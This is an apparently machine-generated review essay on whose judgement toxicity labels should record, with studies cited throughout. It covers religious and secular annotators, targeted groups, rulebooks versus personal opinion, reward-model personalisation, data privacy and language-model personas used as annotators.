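Choosing by user gives the highest average in the table because the table counts only the person who reads the joke. That is reasonable for a joke told privately to someone who enjoys it. But suppose a user whose earlier choices show a taste for insults about Muslims wants help writing to a Muslim colleague. A reward model fitted to this user would favour an abusive message, and the colleague's reaction would not affect the score.

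Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs were less offended by anti-Black posts. A reward model that infers a user's type from earlier choices could easily learn to reward such posts for similar users, even if its designers didn't intend it, because its objective doesn't distinguish a taste for swearing from contempt for a group.

MaxMin would protect the colleague only if Muslims were among the annotators and the software treated them as a separate group. It could also protect objections that don't deserve it, so developers still have to decide which objections should count. For example, if one group took offence at any friendly mention of gay couples, MaxMin might train the assistant to avoid such mentions.

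One sensible approach is to tailor a reply to the user when the user bears most of the consequences, and to apply a common standard when the reply could harm someone else. Users could then decide how much swearing they want, or whether a message of comfort should mention God. The common standard would cover threats, insults aimed at a particular person and calls to shun a minority, whatever the user believes. For example, a Muslim woman could get advice on following religious rules about modesty, but no user could get a message shaming a neighbour for not wearing a hijab. An atheist could get a harsh critique of Catholic doctrine, but not abuse to send to a Catholic classmate.

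Racist jokes that a user promises to keep private are harder to classify. The case for refusing to write them seems stronger, because the assistant can't check the promise and the user could quickly post the jokes to thousands of people. Refusing does police someone's private taste, and the jokes might never hurt anyone, but the user loses only a joke, while the people it demeans never agreed to take the risk.

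The common standard should not depend on the type that a reward model infers for a user. Poddar and colleagues' design infers this type from only two to eight answers, so a person who wanted abusive replies could answer as someone who likes them would. A developer could first score every reply with a separate reward model trained on judgements from the groups that the replies mention, discard the replies that score below a cut-off, and then rank the rest by the user's preferences. A cut-off that was too strict would also discard the gentle joke about the priest.

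## Whose judgement should the labels record?

Whose judgement the labels should record depends on what they are for. A filter that users adjust for themselves should reflect their own reactions. A system that deletes other people's posts needs a written standard that anyone can read and dispute, drafted with the groups it should protect. The people drafting it can't decide which views to reject from the labels alone, because annotators who disagree with the majority may be tolerating racism or may be noticing an insult that others missed.

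### Four possible judges

A post might tell women not to wear the hijab because it symbolises oppression. A developer could ask any of several groups whether the post is toxic: a sample of the public, Muslims, users of the site where it appeared, or trained annotators with a rulebook.

A sample of the public gives everyone's opinion equal weight, so developers can't fill the pool with people who agree with them. But where Muslims are a small minority, they get little say over posts about Muslims. A good sample is also expensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each text would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Kumar and colleagues paid five cents per rating, so 100 ratings for each of their 107,620 comments would have cost about $538,000 instead of $27,000.

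Members of the targeted group may know the history behind an insult, and they suffer most if it stays up. They can still disagree, as Black, LGBTQ and female annotators did about reclaimed slurs. A woman who chose the hijab and a woman whose family forced her to wear it might read the same post about it very differently.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences. Swearing that nobody minds on a gaming forum could upset people on a parish website, and Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues propose choosing annotators' biases deliberately to suit each community. But a survey of a site's current users misses the people who have left, so if abuse has already driven Muslims away, the survey will find few objections to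 it.

A rulebook makes the standard public, and similar posts should get the same label whichever annotator reads them. But someone still has to write the rules, and strict rules can produce odd results. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers agreed closely with each other, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

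In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. They argue that people without medical training shouldn't label medical texts, but that all members of a community should have a say in its norms. They count lived experience as expertise, which would make Muslims the experts on the hijab post. A majority vote weights everyone equally, often without anyone having decided that it should. Jury learning makes that decision explicit because the developer has to name the jurors.

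### Personal opinion or written rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, which Kumar and colleagues asked for with the word "personally". In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view, set out in guidelines, even if they disagree with it. Facebook's moderators, for example, had 300 pages of guidelines.

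When annotators follow a rulebook, disagreement shows that someone made a mistake or that the rules are unclear, and developers can fix either. Disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure when annotators give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they warn against vague instructions that mix the two, which produce labels that are neither a survey of opinion nor the result of a consistent policy.

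To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
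|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, so a dataset with only a sentence or two of instructions probably records personal views, even if its creators wanted a common standard. The researchers had picked tweets that split three earlier annotators two to one, so agreement on ordinary tweets would probably be higher in all three groups.

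The agreement figures also imply that the rarer of the two labels made up about 20% of answers in the first and last rows and 17% with detailed guidelines. If the rarer label was the same each time, the guidelines barely changed how often people called a tweet hateful, and mainly increased agreement about which tweets were hateful.

High agreement shows that annotators can follow a rulebook, but the rulebook may still be wrong. Röttger and colleagues recorded gender but not religion, so we also don't know whether a rulebook would shrink the gap between religious and non-religious annotators. Repeating their experiment with devout and secular annotators in each group would be cheap. If Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.84 fell to nearly 1 under detailed guidelines, developers who use rulebooks could worry less about who the annotators are and more about who writes the rules.

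### Labels from the people a post targets

The hijab post comes from *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that compares the judgements of targeted groups with those of outsiders. It contains about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims and Jews. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post. The Muslim raters found the hijab post toxic, and the outsiders did not.

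Overall, members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. Suvarna and colleagues therefore recommend treating the targeted group's labels as the standard. But annotators had to judge whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so outsiders had to guess how other people would feel. They may have flagged more posts out of caution, without being more offended themselves. Software also generated the posts and many of the conversations around them, so the figures may not hold for real posts and conversations.

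Two panels of three people often disagree by chance, so the 27.5% should also be compared with a baseline. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the eight groups, and about 40% of posts were toxic. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that two random panels would disagree on 18% to 26% of posts. Group membership may therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, although chance would not make outsiders consistently stricter.

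The researchers then trained the same small language model on different labels and tested it against the targeted groups' labels:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Targeted group's | 75.2% |

The test favours the last row, whose training labels are the same kind as the test labels. Even so, its lead over the majority vote is about two of the 669 test posts. Including the targeted group in the pool seems to have mattered more than excluding everyone else.

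### When annotators dispute the categories

Annotators may also reject the question they are asked. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and let them comment freely. In their 5,372 comments, participants raised many concerns outside those categories. Some found distorted faces disturbing, and others thought an image was harmless but the request used to generate it was racist, although the instructions were to concentrate on the image.

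Annotators also rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, by 0.34 points for White annotators and 0.14 for Black annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. This fits the idea that outsiders in *ModelCitizens* were being cautious on other people's behalf. It also means that an annotator's answer to "Is this harmful?" can depend on whom they have in mind.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify moral concerns in the comments. Comments about purity, often prompted by nudity, tended to get higher harm ratings, and annotators agreed slightly less about them. The researchers didn't compare annotators by religion, so the study doesn't show whether religious annotators rated these comments differently. GPT-4o was also unreliable at identifying moral concerns. In a test on Reddit posts, only 31% of those it marked as concerning purity did.

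A minority of annotators wrote most of the comments, and a third wrote none. Wang and colleagues want to keep policy-based categories and use comments to find their gaps. A comment box would suit a rulebook's trial run, when its writers can still change the rules.

### Annotators who tolerate racism

The hardest case for perspectivism is disagreement that arises because some annotators tolerate racism. Suppose 100 people label an anti-Black post, and 25 of them, who hold racist beliefs, call it harmless. The soft label is 75% toxic if everyone is included and 100% if those 25 are left out. The lower figure describes opinion in the pool more accurately, but it makes the post look less harmful because some annotators don't care about the people it hurts.

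Now suppose only the 25 Muslims among 100 annotators recognise a coded insult in another post, so the split is again 25 to 75. A developer who sides with the majority gets the racist post right and the coded insult wrong, and one who sides with the minority does the reverse. Always siding with whoever flags a post would get both right, but it would also let a few people who dislike swearing remove "holy shit, you are perfect!"

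Fleisig and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by separating two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but that doesn't necessarily make them prejudiced. If they understand an insult better than the other annotators do, the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice. Telling whether the annotator or the average is prejudiced requires knowledge about the insult and a view about whose harm counts.

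It seems better for developers to write a rule against racist posts and keep any annotator who applies it accurately than to exclude people who score high on a racism questionnaire. Someone would have to choose the questions and the cut-off, which is itself a moral judgement. The scale that Sap and colleagues used includes the statement that minorities push too hard for equal rights, and people who agree with it could fairly say that the developer was removing political opponents. Exclusion would also discard their labels on threats or spam, which might be as good as anyone's.

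Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivism treats sincere judgements as true. An annotator can sincerely find a racist post harmless and be wrong. Valette adds that recording discrimination makes it measurable but does not fight it. This is a good argument against training a moderation system to give tolerance of racism equal weight, but a weaker one against keeping the labels, since nobody can correct for that tolerance without knowing how common it is.

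*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which collects and analyses separate labels, from strong perspectivism, which also trains and tests models on them. A developer could keep the 25 tolerant labels for research but leave them out of training, and publish the reason. Fleisig and colleagues want developers to state such limits, because people can't contest a limit set by an unexplained average.

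### Devout and secular annotators

The argument for overruling annotators who tolerate racism is that they disregard harm to other people. That argument doesn't apply to devout annotators who flag swearing or secular annotators who don't. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" may bother a devout reader, who should be able to hide it, but that isn't a good reason to delete it for everyone. A dataset for personal filters should include both groups' labels.

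Blasphemy is a harder case. A post that mocks the Virgin Birth attacks a belief rather than the people who hold it, unlike a post that calls Catholics perverts. Believers may reply that this distinction is artificial, because mocking what they hold sacred can be a way of telling them they are unwelcome. Sometimes it is, for instance when someone repeatedly posts such mockery on a parish's page.

But if offence at blasphemy were enough to remove a post, believers could silence former members of their faith and each other. Many Muslims, for example, consider it blasphemous to worship Jesus as the Son of God, as Christians do. A public vote wouldn't solve this, since a devout country might ban mockery of religion and a secular one might permit abuse of believers. A rulebook that protects people but not doctrines is more defensible, provided believers help to write it. Without their help, secular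 annotators could mistake attacks on people for criticism of religion, as Muslims might say the outsiders did with the hijab post.

### Recruiting by religiosity

Recruitment sites often let researchers select people by religious affiliation, but affiliation doesn't show how devout they are. Researchers can use a short screening survey to ask how important religion is to them and how often they attend services. Asking several days before the labelling would make the questions and the labelling less likely to influence each other.

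The number of people needed depends on whether researchers want to compare groups on a single comment or on average across many. Suppose 40% of non-religious people and 55% of very religious people would flag a comment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on that comment alone, researchers need about 170 people from each group. To find that many very religious people in a pool like Kumar and colleagues', where 31% were very religious, they would need to screen about 550 people. Detecting an average difference across hundreds of comments takes far fewer ratings per comment.

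Equal-sized groups are good for comparison but can misrepresent a site's users. A panel in which half the annotators are very religious would put the comment's toxicity at 47.5%. If only 10% of users are very religious, weighting the groups by their share of users gives 41.5%.

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend limiting how many items each person labels, so that a few busy annotators don't dominate. Like Ghafouri and colleagues, they would check each person's answers against that person's earlier ones. They would also tell annotators what the labels are for, because people judge differently when they know someone might face punishment. In an experiment they cite, annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned.

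### Documentation and privacy

A dataset should come with the exact question annotators were asked, the full guidelines and an account of how its creators chose annotators. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of items each person labelled, any filtering of annotators and the reasons for discarding data. Where possible, they want creators to release individual labels as well as combined ones. For rulebook datasets, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline annotators applied to each text. A reader could then see whether annotators marked a joke about a priest for breaking a rule on swearing or one on religious hatred.

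The documentation should give the wording of the question about religion, when annotators answered it, and how many people from each religious group labelled each text, because a description such as "diverse annotators" includes almost none of this information.

Such detail can expose people. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and scientific research with legal safeguards can be another. Annotators can withdraw their consent later, but by then other people may have copied a public dataset.

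The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but deleting names may not make data anonymous. Nearly every set of answers in Kumar and colleagues' survey is unique, so someone who knew an annotator's age, education and family could perhaps find their row and learn how religious they are.

Dataset creators could instead publish counts for each text, such as "three of five very religious annotators found this toxic". Counts for very small groups need extra care, because a count of one still describes a single person. Counts show the religious split but don't let researchers model individual annotators, which has predicted labels better than using their traits has. Keeping individual records under a controlled access agreement would allow both uses but make the dataset harder to check.

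### Can language models stand in for missing annotators?

A developer who can't find enough devout annotators might ask a language model to answer as one. Current evidence gives little reason to trust the resulting labels. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) told three models to label 500 social media posts in the role of, for example, a Muslim or an atheist. The religious personas mostly agreed on the labels, with an alpha of 0.86 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.83 for Mistral-Medium and 0.63 for Qwen3-32B.

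Real religious groups might also agree on most of these posts, and the dataset doesn't record its human annotators' religion. Yang and colleagues could compare personas with real groups only by age and ethnicity, on questions about sentiment and common sense. Adding a persona made little difference on those questions, and models with a persona matched older Black annotators less well than the same models without one.

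Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) report more promising results in *Personas with Attitudes*. Personas made two small models' toxicity labels more varied, and the same persona had similar effects each time, though that doesn't make the labels accurate. On anti-Black posts, one model's average toxicity rating was 4.69 out of 5 with Black personas and 4.61 with conservative ones. The other model's averages were 4.51 and 4.58, the opposite of the order that human studies suggest. The clearest differences concerned the reclaimed n-word, so the models may reproduce the best-known disagreements between groups but not the everyday ones.

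Even a persona whose labels match a group's average could misrepresent the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They found that the models misportrayed groups and made their members seem more alike than they are. A simulated devout annotator who always objects to swearing would leave out the many devout people who don't.

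The usual checks may not catch these errors. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator without reducing agreement in the pool. The annotators were split into a larger and a smaller group, in ratios ranging from nine against one to five against five. A model could pass while ignoring the smaller group, but it rarely passed if it followed that group faithfully. A developer who wants to replace missing devout annotators with a model therefore still has to recruit at least some devout people to compare it with.

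Language models look more useful for applying a rulebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three trained doctoral students on texts from 14 political science papers. The models and students followed the same written instructions, and recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The texts weren't chosen for toxicity, so the result still needs to be tested with moderation rules. If it holds there, developers could spend less on applying the rules and more on devout, secular and targeted people to help write them.
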